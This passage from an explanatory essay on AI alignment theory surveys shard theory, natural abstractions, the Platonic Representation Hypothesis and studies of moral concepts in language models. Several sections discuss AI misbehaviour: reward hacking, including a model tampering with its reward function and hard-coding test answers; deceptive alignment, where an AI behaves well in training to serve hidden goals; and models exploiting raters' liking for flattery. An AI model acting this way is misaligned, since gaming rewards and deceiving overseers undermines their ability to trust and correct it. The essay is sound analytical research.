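Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may imitate the stereotype of reward-seeking AI described in their training data, and partly because he thinks it would be easy to train a model to seek reward on purpose. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He would accept that he was wrong if researchers published a system that chose reward over the task in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, without being trained or told to, and that also tried to influence the reward signal.

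Turner argues that the familiar cases of "reward hacking" are different from seeking reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, but it may not care about the reward itself. As evidence that models rarely do, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a Claude model to tamper with its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate comes from a single experiment, and Turner admits that researchers have no reliable way to test for reward-seeking that doesn't involve tampering.

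The distinction is useful, but it gives little reassurance about transfer. A model that has learned to make tests pass when its developers wanted working software has the same problem as the robot that collects zirconia, whether or not the model cares about reward.

Turner stopped writing about the theory for a time, partly because he felt misunderstood and partly because he had not yet confirmed by experiment that trained networks contain several context-dependent shards. He turned to experiments and later said he had found evidence of these shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

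## Do separately trained models learn the same concepts?

Wentworth's reply and Turner's diamond plan both depend on different minds arriving at the same concepts. Researchers can test part of this assumption by training networks separately and comparing what the networks learn. Most comparisons so far have been between image models and text models.

### How to compare two networks

When a network processes an image or a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a vector. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same examples and check whether examples whose vectors are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Comparing the vectors number by number would be meaningless, because the fifth number in one network has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other. To compare an image network with a text network, researchers give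 the first a set of images and the second their captions.

A common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each of $n$ examples, find the $k$ closest other examples in network A and the $k$ closest in network B, and count how many appear in both sets. Dividing by $k$ and averaging gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here is an invented case with five materials and $k=1$:

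| Material | Closest in the image network | Closest in the text network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Zirconia | Graphite | No |
| Zirconia | Diamond | Glass | No |
| Glass | Zirconia | Zirconia | Yes |
| Graphite | Coal | Diamond | No |
| Coal | Graphite | Graphite | Yes |

Two of the five match, so the score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 here. These networks score higher than that, but they disagree about diamond. The image network puts it next to zirconia, which looks similar, and the text network puts it next to graphite, which is also carbon. Because the score averages over many examples, it can be high even when the networks disagree about the single concept a goal may depend on.

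Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of examples, including distant ones. It equals 1 if the tables are the same up to a constant factor.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks with different designs, training objectives and types of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up modelling the world itself.

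Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using $k=10$. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The scores reached only about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours matched on average, though chance would give only 0.01. They left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

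"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's argument from limited capacity, which implies that a system with more memory has less need for the short summaries that other minds use.

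They also gave a mathematical argument about networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together in time. Under idealized conditions, such a network comes to measure the similarity of two observations, up to a constant, as

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If diamonds and rings each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance. This ratio depends only on the scenes, so one network that sees pictures and another that reads descriptions would learn the same similarities. But the argument requires that each event correspond to exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real data don't meet this condition. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

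### Recomputing the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their vectors are longer, which inflates CKA. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, with $n$ examples and $d$ numbers per vector, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 examples and vectors of length 4,096, that is 0.8. Real networks' vectors are far from random, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with vector length. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks.

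Their correction shuffles the captions so they no longer match their images, then repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated pairs rarely exceed. A raw score $s$ above the threshold becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, and anything lower becomes zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

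Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which examples are neighbours but not in how far apart examples are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

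Even the weaker claim depends on how many examples the researchers use. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointed out that with 1,024 examples, two pictures can be neighbours because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

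When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between images and text held steady as the collection grew. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words. Vision and language models apparently share broad categories but arrange their members differently. Broad categories would let the diamond gatherer tell diamonds from cars, as almost any network could, but its developers also want it to tell diamond from zirconia.

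Other recent papers trace part of the disagreement to how strict each measure is. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), relations between examples converge across the whole dataset, not just among close neighbours, but convergence weakens as the test requires more exact agreement on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arranged the possible criteria in a lattice, a kind of mathematical ordering. The original hypothesis is about agreement at the top of the lattice, but its evidence comes from a criterion near the bottom.

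Transferring a value doesn't require the top of the lattice. A concept can carry over between two models, in the sense of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, even if the distances between examples differ greatly between them. So a more direct test is to try translating one model's representations into the other's.

### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a translator for text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, usually for search. They gave it vectors from two models that had processed different sets of a million passages, so no vector in one set had a counterpart in the other. The translator learned to map both sets into a shared space and back out. Its training favoured translations that another network could not distinguish from real vectors, that preserved the similarities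 between passages, and that recovered the original vectors when translated back. Like de Blanc, Jha and colleagues ran their search from several starting points and kept the best result.

They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each translation was closest to the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. It was between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some of these matches were easy because several of the models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors nearly always matched without translation. But the method also worked for models with different origins. For one such pair, it found the correct vector 99% of the time, while the untranslated vectors almost never matched.

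This is some of the best evidence that separately trained models organize information in compatible ways. Its limits are also relevant to ontology shift, because a translation can work very well on familiar material and fail elsewhere. The translator had learned from web searches and Wikipedia passages, and when Jha and colleagues tried it on medical records, its accuracy for the same pair of models fell to 60%. For the worst pair, it fell to 1%. All but one of the models handled only text, and the exception had learned from captioned images.

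### A proof, and what can break it

The training algorithm can also make separately trained networks represent their inputs in the same way. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved this for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Such a network can solve the same task in many ways. One layer might multiply its value for a stone's hardness by some number $a$, and the next layer might divide by $a$. The predictions are the same for every $a$, but if $a$ is 10, hard and soft stones are much further apart in the first of these layers than if $a$ is 1. Almost all the perfect solutions differ from one another in this way.

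The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. To a good approximation, it minimizes the loss $\ell$ plus a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The second term is large when noise in individual examples keeps pushing the weights around. In the simplest version of the hardness example, it contains $a^2 + 1/a^2$, which is smallest at $a=1$. Training therefore selects one of the many equally accurate solutions. Ziyin and Chuang showed that two networks of different widths and depths end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from rotation and scale. The result holds even if each network sees the data through a different reversible linear transformation, which serves as a crude stand-in for images and text.

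Real networks aren't linear, and Ziyin and Chuang described several ways the result can fail even in linear ones. It fails if training uses weight decay, a common practice that penalizes large weights, or if the steps are so small that the noise disappears. It also fails if training stops at an imperfect solution, or if the shared solution is too sensitive to small changes in the weights for the algorithm to settle there. Finally, it can fail if the networks predict different quantities, or if each receives information the other lacks.

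The last two conditions matter most for natural abstractions, because a very different mind would probably have different senses and different things to predict. The proof also supports Wentworth less than its title suggests. All the solutions in the hardness example predict equally well, so the world doesn't determine which one a network learns. The networks agree because of the training algorithm, and a mind that learns differently might not agree with them.

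### The shared-data explanation

Critics of the Platonic hypothesis think models converge for a more mundane reason, which is that their training data reflects what people notice. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they mostly photograph and write about the same things, such as dogs, chairs and cars. Their cameras record the light that human eyes can see. Networks of similar design should be expected to agree when they learn from these records. The critics accept that convergence is real, but doubt that it would extend to a mind that had learned from, say, quantum simulations or the large-scale structure of the universe.

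Defenders can answer that training on enough kinds of data would remove the peculiarities of each. The critics reply that the combined data would still come from instruments people built, at scales people chose to study. They add that physics uses different concepts at different scales, and that these don't always fit together neatly. Some also object to Wentworth's example of a gas, because physicists have to decide how finely to divide its possible states before they can calculate its entropy. That objection is weaker against the three quantities Wentworth relies on (energy, volume and the number of molecules), because they don't depend on that choice.

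Some experiments support the shared-data explanation. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much training data two models shared while keeping dataset size, task and model design fixed. More overlap generally produced higher CKA. This shows that shared data contributes to agreement, but not that it accounts for all of it. Estimating how much the world itself contributes would require measuring the agreement that remains when the models share no data. Even that agreement could partly reflect human choices if the models were trained on two halves of one dataset, because the same people collected both.

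*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares all 435 pairs among 30 models. Pairs agreed more when the less-trained model had seen more data. A model that sees more data learns more about both the world and what people choose to record, so either could explain the increased agreement.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would train networks in the same world without a shared human record of it. Researchers could build two simulated worlds with different laws and let networks of several designs explore them, giving each network different senses and having it collect its own data. If the structure of the world produces shared concepts, networks in the same world should learn similar concepts despite their different senses and designs. Networks of the same design in different worlds should learn much less similar concepts. If design and shared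 data explain most of the similarity, the pattern should be reversed. In 2021, Wentworth proposed a step toward this test, which was to train different learners in a world with known abstractions.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (September 2026) still described it as an open question whether large models resemble each other because they share training data or because the data reflects the same world. It offers partial evidence that the world's structure contributes, because models trained on quite different image collections have some structure in common.

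*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a test outside everyday photographs and text. It covers 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas as text, while others take the positions of atoms. The models became more alike as their performance improved. People's choices of what to photograph can't easily explain this trend, but human influence could still contribute to it, because scientists chose the substances and much of the training data came from simulations based on human theories.

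Even less research has compared agents that learn by acting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that most research has compared networks that process fixed images or text, rather than ones that predict the results of actions. Testing such agents could also show whether they use a shared representation to make decisions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues for this kind of task-based evidence because a high similarity score might reflect a spurious correlation.

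### Whether agreement grows with capability

The natural abstraction reply depends on agreement between models persisting as AI systems become more capable. Huh and colleagues found that agreement increased with capability, but Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with 55 language models, including many newer ones, and found that the trend had stalled. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge than any in the original study did not agree more with vision models. The old trend line predicted their agreement less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

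The vision models may be responsible for the stall. Koepke and colleagues compared the newer language models with four sizes of a single vision model, and left to later work what happens when both kinds of model improve. The stall also doesn't show that models are diverging, and agreement among language models remains very high. When six language models from different families processed captions of images from the same category, their similarity rankings correlated at 0.94–0.98. This is encouraging for transfer, because an AI's successor will probably learn from much the same data. But if shared data is what keeps models' concepts alike, the agreement could weaken once systems learn mainly from their own experiments.

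These measurements also can't distinguish Wentworth's prediction from Yudkowsky's prediction of alien concepts. A network that is still learning to predict human photographs and text will move closer to human concepts as it improves, whether or not a much more capable mind would keep those concepts. To test whether it would, researchers would need to follow a single system as it makes its own discoveries and check whether its earlier concepts can still be computed from its later ones.

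## Are human values a concept that different minds share?

An AI could share the concepts of "car", "dog" and "tree" with people and still have no concept of what people value. Wentworth is therefore much more confident that different minds share concepts of the inputs to human values, the things people care about, than that they share a concept of the values themselves.

Liberty is an example of an input. Two people can agree on what liberty is and which prisoners lack it, and still disagree about why it matters or how much safety they would give up for it. They can disagree about this only because they share the concept. An AI could also share the concept and give liberty no weight.

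Wentworth suspects that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values" as a whole. But he accepts Soares's point that they may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

One commenter on this view contrasted the concept of a sphere, which most civilizations would come up with on their own, with the exact shape of a human body. Hardly any aliens would think of that shape unprompted, but those who dealt with people would soon need a shorthand for it. The commenter thinks the concept of human values is like that of the body's shape. That would be enough for Wentworth's plan of finding a concept inside an AI and making it the AI's goal. But it would be bad news for anyone who hopes to instill altruism in an AI through well-designed training, because altruism would be one of many values the AI could develop.

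### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky granted that an AI may share purely predictive concepts such as "electron". He expected a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst match for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's internals.

His example is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on the mind trying to understand it, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or only by whether it can predict the answer. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. But he considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective, and thinks most people miss this because they mistake a boundary drawn by their own minds for a feature of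 the world.

By this standard, "beautiful stone" is reflective but "diamond" is not, since a stone's chemical bonds don't depend on who is looking at it. Readers of the thread disagreed about how reflective human values are. One thought that people's values could be described from the outside, like the behaviour of any animal. Another replied that many of them concern a person's own emotional states, or having some control over one's own future. A robot's goal of minimizing the amount of blue in the world is much less reflective, because it refers to the robot only if the robot is blue.

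Another commenter pointed out that people could learn what an alien species values, or finds easy to understand, without the mental machinery they use to examine themselves. This seems to be the best answer to Yudkowsky. What people find beautiful depends on human brains, but for a robot, human brains are part of the environment. It can learn which stones people admire the same way it learns which stones scratch glass.

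Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the robot forms its own version of the concept, so that "beautiful" means whatever the robot finds appealing. People rarely have to separate "what I find appealing" from "what humans find appealing" because their brains are so similar. An AI has a different architecture, different sensors and different ways of acting, so the stones it finds appealing could be nothing like the ones people admire.

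### Representing a value without sharing it

A reply in the same thread argued that any system that predicts people well will represent their values "as somewhat explicit variables", because people behave enough like goal-seekers that modelling them that way saves a lot of computation. The question *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* makes the same case for models trained on the whole internet. Betrayal, autonomy and fairness come up constantly in what people write and do, so a model that has to predict people needs these concepts as much as it needs "tree". Fairness has no precise definition, but the model could learn the same vague concept that people have.

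Wentworth, arguing for a position he doesn't hold, described how an AI might manage without thinking in human concepts. If it could simulate the world as quantum fields, it could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award points. One commenter objected that to predict a philosopher's next word, the AI would still have to read the word out of its simulation, and training on text would give it constant practice at that. Another answered that this works only while there is a real person to predict. When the AI acts unobserved, "a person would accept this" has to refer to something in its own model, which might be a stand-in that matched people's reactions only during training.

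No realistic system could run such a simulation, so the case for explicit representation is strong for any AI that learns from human data. But the commenter who made that case conceded that there is little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the ones it represents. An actor can play a serial killer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone. The commenter still thought the representation would be useful, because researchers with good enough interpretability tools could extract it and use it as a starting point for giving an AI better goals. This leaves open whether ordinary training would make the AI use the representation as a goal.

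### Harwood's pixel game

Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, thinks the hypothesis is wrong even for ordinary concepts. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), he argues that when minds converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike.

Harwood's central example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the four-by-four square in the middle. Both have to use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction for every pixel. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to form "rim" and "middle", although both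 see the grid in the same way and have the same limits.

These concepts are unrelated. The middle square contains 16 of the 36 pixels in the grid and 8 of the 18 in the top half, which is the same proportion, so knowing that a pixel is in the top half gives no information about whether it is in the middle.

Harwood also discusses honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People can understand the dance only because some of them wanted to and spent years studying it. He suspects that once the hypothesis is limited to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

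Wentworth accepted only one of these conditions, that the minds must share mostly the same environment. He thinks different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He also agreed that if generally capable minds with different goals failed to converge, the hypothesis would be false. He thinks each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow agent uses some of them, and a highly capable one needs nearly all of them or can learn them when necessary. An agent can avoid them by reasoning about every detail, which is correct but takes a lot of computation, or by using concepts that don't fit the world, which takes little computation but leads to mistakes.

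The players in Harwood's game are narrow because nothing in it rewards A for knowing about the rim. One commenter suggested that both play on the same grid. A would then need the concepts "rim" and "middle" to predict what B will do, just as an AI that lives among people needs a concept of what they want. But A would still be scored the same way. The players want opposite colours for 18 of the 36 pixels, so A would mostly use its understanding of B to predict which pixels it will have to flip back.

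### Whether natural abstractions depend on the observer

Another critic raised a similar problem using Wentworth's favourite example, a gas. Pressure is a useful concept for people because they care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared only about the position of one particle might have no use for it.

Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the best summary for that agent, because collisions also destroy any finer information it could realistically have about where the particle will be much later. An agent can choose what to ignore, but only among the things its instruments let it distinguish. He mentioned one exception, a goal that depends on a very fine detail of the particle's position. Nothing would help the agent predict that detail, so no summary would be useful.

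The critic concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since an observer with different sensors might need a different summary, and Wentworth agreed. The critic then asked about an AI that develops a goal involving tiny molecular patterns during training, and whose concepts change to suit that goal. Wentworth answered that some goals favor general intelligence. For example, in a board game where players learn the winning conditions only near the end, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building tools that will be useful whatever the conditions are. He expects dangerous AIs to be general in this way, so that they could learn any natural abstraction when they needed it and would probably already keep track of the general properties of humans.

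The critic found this plausible. People can't see heat, for example, but they can build thermal cameras, so the effects of an observer's original senses should fade as it becomes more capable. The critic still wanted quantitative arguments that these effects fade enough.

Wentworth's answer has a further weakness for values. It predicts convergence among agents that are already very capable, but training may form an AI's values much earlier. At that stage the AI has only some of the natural abstractions, and its tasks and sensors determine which ones. It might settle on a goal that uses a different concept from the one its developers had in mind before it learns theirs.

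### Many moralities that fit the same facts

Two minds can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is good. One critic of the hypothesis imagines a model of the world with two states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, "stay" and "swap". Nearly everyone who used this model would stay in a good world and swap a bad one. But if they disagreed about which real situations were good, they would do opposite things despite sharing the same concepts.

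Another sceptic expects the hypothesis to hold for most concepts but not for moral ones, because the facts are compatible with infinitely many moralities. A defender replied that natural abstractions might supply the possible norms without determining which one to choose. The objection works against the idea that any capable mind would arrive at human values by itself, as it might arrive at the concept of a sphere. It is weaker against the idea that an AI could learn what people value by dealing with them, because what people value is a fact about them, however many other moralities are possible.

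*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* discusses the worry that too many natural concepts could be called "human values". It responds that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more learning algorithms favour it and if it is easier to locate in efficient representations of the universe, so AI systems should tend to use the most natural candidate.

That may be right about what AI systems would use, but the most natural concept of human values may not be the one people want them to use. Someone who is trying to quit smoking may keep buying cigarettes, and what they usually choose predicts what they will do tomorrow better than what they wish they chose. For a system that learns to predict behaviour, the simplest concept of values might therefore be what people actually choose, while its developers want it to care about what people would endorse after thinking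 it over.

The commenter who expected predictors to represent human values was less confident about these reflective values, but thought predictors would probably represent them too. People's values often change in a fairly orderly way. For example, the commenter watched a cousin grow up and could guess what the cousin would later care about. Knowing what someone will eventually think also helps to predict what they say before then, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes.

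Another participant doubted that there is a right answer. What people pursue often differs from what they claim to value, and this participant thought neither forms a coherent framework that would still apply in very unfamiliar circumstances. They described trusting an AI to pick out the essential part and discard the rest as "a desperate gamble".

The example of the cousin also has limits as evidence. Billions of people have grown up, and many have written about it, so a system trained to predict people has plenty of data on how values usually change with age. But nobody has reflected for a thousand years with the help of a superhuman adviser, so the system has no examples of where that would lead, and a concept of it would help little with prediction.

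### Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers can use language models to test whether systems that predict people represent moral concepts. They usually give a model sentences that involve a concept and similar ones that don't, then find the direction in its internal activity that separates the two groups. Many of these studies use Moral Foundations Theory from psychology, which divides moral judgement into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

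In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They derived a direction for each concern from short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Every direction worked to some extent in every model before the further training, so predicting text had been enough to produce them. Some of the effects may have been weak, since the lowest reported chance of ranking a relevant post above a comparison post was 55%, and guessing would give 50%. The directions also influenced the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, which shifted steadily as expected in 68 of 70 cases when Yu and colleagues added a direction to a model's activity.

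*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the cosine between each pair of such directions. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Six moral directions in a small model had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral ones such as tense and topic. If each moral direction consists of a part common to all six and a part of its own, the common part accounts for about a quarter of its squared length. The common part might represent morality, but the study didn't rule out that it represents emotional charge instead. The moral directions did not fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, but six directions are too few for any result to have been statistically significant.

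Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to ease a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two conflicting concerns accounted for only about 12% of the direction for a dilemma, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns. This is relevant to Wentworth's distinction because people who share the inputs often trade them off differently. The concepts of care and authority apparently make up only a small part of the model's representation of a conflict between them, and the direction for a dilemma indicates that a conflict exists but not how to resolve it.

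Other studies find less separation between moral and factual judgments. Lu, Song and Wang had a model support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found one dominant direction that tracked its verdicts (*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, 2025). Almost the same direction tracked whether the model accepted simple facts about the alphabet. When the researchers pushed the model along this direction, it changed its answers and made up reasons for them, such as that "i" comes before "h". They report a similar direction in eight models. A model could still represent moral concepts such as care and loyalty separately while expressing its final verdicts along a single direction.

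*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models confuse different kinds of good. When people rated a set of sentences for morality and for grammar, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water. When it estimated how valuable the objects in a set of sentences were, its answers correlated more strongly with the morality of the sentence (0.73) than with the object's real price (0.24). Yet its moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97), so developers who checked only the moral concept would have missed the problem. Some model families were affected much more than others, and the effect didn't depend on model size.

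### Stability across training and languages

The further training that turns a model into an assistant changes these representations differently depending on the developer. Yu and colleagues found that it made care easier to distinguish in one Llama model, sanctity easier to distinguish in a Mistral model, and all five concerns harder to distinguish in a Qwen model. The training rearranged existing concepts and did not create new ones.

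Researchers disagree about whether values relate to one another in language models as they do in people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that the directions for values inside language models preserve this circle and separate conservation from openness to change. But *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that the directions for security, a conservation value, and self-direction, an openness value, are similar to each other. Part of the evidence in *Steering Geometry* is a two-dimensional map of a space with far more dimensions, and such maps can make groups look more distinct than they are.

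Directions for values seem to work across languages even when a model's judgements differ between them. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tests models on 86,400 dilemmas about Chinese social values in six languages. The models often responded differently to the same dilemma in different languages, but a direction found in one language could steer them in another. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also reports successful steering in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

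The differences in judgement don't simply reflect the values of the people who speak each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used dilemmas that native speakers had judged in their own languages, and found only sparse and inconsistent links between the models' decisions and those speakers' moral values. These results fit Wentworth's distinction quite well. Models apparently have much the same value concepts in every language, but they weigh them differently depending on the language, and often not as its speakers would.

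### What this shows about more capable systems

The human moral concepts found in these models support the claim that systems that predict people represent what people value. This finding, like the agreement between image and text models, is weaker evidence about an AI that learns mainly from its own experience. Yudkowsky's prediction is also about concepts that depend on an AI's own workings, while most of these studies test how models respond to descriptions of what people do.

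The method also makes it easy to find the concepts researchers look for. Reblitz-Richardson's six non-moral directions, including one for tense, identified their concepts perfectly on at least one layer of the model. So a direction for loyalty shows that the model can distinguish loyalty from other things, but not that a model would, on its own, divide morality the way psychologists do.

A more informative test would check whether an agent uses the same representation of harm when it reads about someone else's plan and when it chooses its own, and whether it still does so as it learns from its own actions. If the representations differed, or became different with learning, that would support Yudkowsky. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* partly addresses this by comparing the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses on instruction. Some internal units were involved in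 both kinds of expression, while others were active in only one.

Even that test would be harder to run on a system far more capable than people, because all of these comparisons rely on human judgements. Cho and colleagues could tell that a model was confusing grammar with morality because people had rated the same sentences. There would be no human ratings to compare with the AI's for plans that people cannot understand.

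## Does training tie an AI's goals to the intended concept?

An AI can understand what people value without pursuing it, so the arguments from natural abstractions and shard theory both work only if training attaches the AI's goal to the concept its developers intended. Even if the AI has learned that concept, reward reinforces whatever was steering its behavior at the time, which could be a proxy such as the approval of the people rating its answers.

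In his exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed more about whether training ties an AI's goals to the intended concept than about whether the AI's concepts are alien. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to tie them reliably either, but he had earlier described one way it might happen.

### Wentworth's window

The second step in *Alignment By Default* is to train a network on data about what people want, such as ratings of an AI's answers. The network can fit these ratings using a model of what people value (a value-model) or a model of how the ratings come about (a rater-model). With enough data, the rater-model fits better because it also predicts the raters' mistakes.

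Wentworth hopes for training data that is good enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the network to learn how the raters behave. The network would then use "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy". He thought most training objectives would fail to meet both conditions, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish human values from the raters' behavior.

In an invented example, developers want an AI to value honesty, and raters mark 100 of its answers as good or bad. The raters judge most answers correctly, but they like being flattered.

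| Kind of answer | Number | Rating | Value-model predicts | Rater-model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | Good | Good | Good |
| False | 44 | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| False but flattering | 6 | Good | Bad | Good |

The value-model gets 94 ratings right and the rater-model gets all 100. Suppose the learner assumes that raters also slip at random 5% of the time. Each of the six flattering falsehoods is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under the rater-model, so together they favour it by

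$$19^6 \approx 47 \text{ million to } 1.$$

Training can still produce the value-model if the learner's initial bias towards it is larger than that. The learner might have such a bias because it already has a concept of honesty but would have to build a model of the raters from scratch.

Now suppose the raters carelessly slip on 30% of answers of every kind. They would mark about four of the six flattering falsehoods good and two bad. The two bad ratings cancel two of the good ones, leaving evidence of only $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5 to 1, for the rater-model. A small initial preference for honesty would outweigh that, so these data might fall within Wentworth's window.

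But careless rating also hides distinctions that the developers need. If honest and confident answers differ in only six cases, the noise makes it hard for the learner to tell that the developers wanted honesty and not confidence. Collecting more ratings would fix this by averaging out the random errors, but it would also strengthen the evidence for the rater-model, because the raters' systematic errors don't average out. With 1,000 answers and the same error rates, there would be 60 flattering falsehoods, of which raters would mark about 42 good and 18 bad. The evidence for the rater-model would then be $(0.7/0.3)^{24}$, or about 680 million to 1.

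Real training doesn't compare two hypotheses this neatly, and a network might settle on honesty and stop learning before it fits the last few ratings. Developers could also find the six mistakes and correct them, though this gets harder once an AI's answers are too difficult for raters to check.

The value-model may also gain little advantage from already being in the system. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a system that predicts people well would already have concepts of what various groups *say* about values. Those concepts would match ratings better than the values themselves do, so training might select one of them without building anything new.

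### The right concept in the wrong role

In the comments on the post, Wentworth argued that natural abstractions at least make rough approximations of the intended concept unlikely. If nearly every capable learner forms an accurate concept of what people want, training probably won't settle on a distorted one.

Another commenter answered that this argument doesn't cover *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI has some other goal and behaves well during training because it expects that to serve the goal. Such an AI needs an accurate concept of what its developers want in order to predict them. If pretraining supplies this concept before the AI has settled goals, the AI could either adopt it as a goal or use it only for prediction. The commenter even considered this a reason to expect deceptive alignment, since an AI with other goals could score well simply by acting on the model of its developers'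 wishes that it already has.

In the invented dataset, an AI that wanted something unrelated to honesty could get all 100 ratings right by predicting the raters. The data couldn't distinguish it from an AI that valued the raters' approval, and both would beat an AI that was simply honest. The objection is right about this limit of ratings, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an AI that predicts raters to serve an unrelated goal. Such an AI would already need a goal that extends beyond the current task and a reason to think that good behaviour now will serve it. Shard theorists expect the intended values to form before an AI can reason this way, but as Turner later acknowledged, language models read about AI training before their own reinforcement learning begins.

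### Bad code and the villain persona

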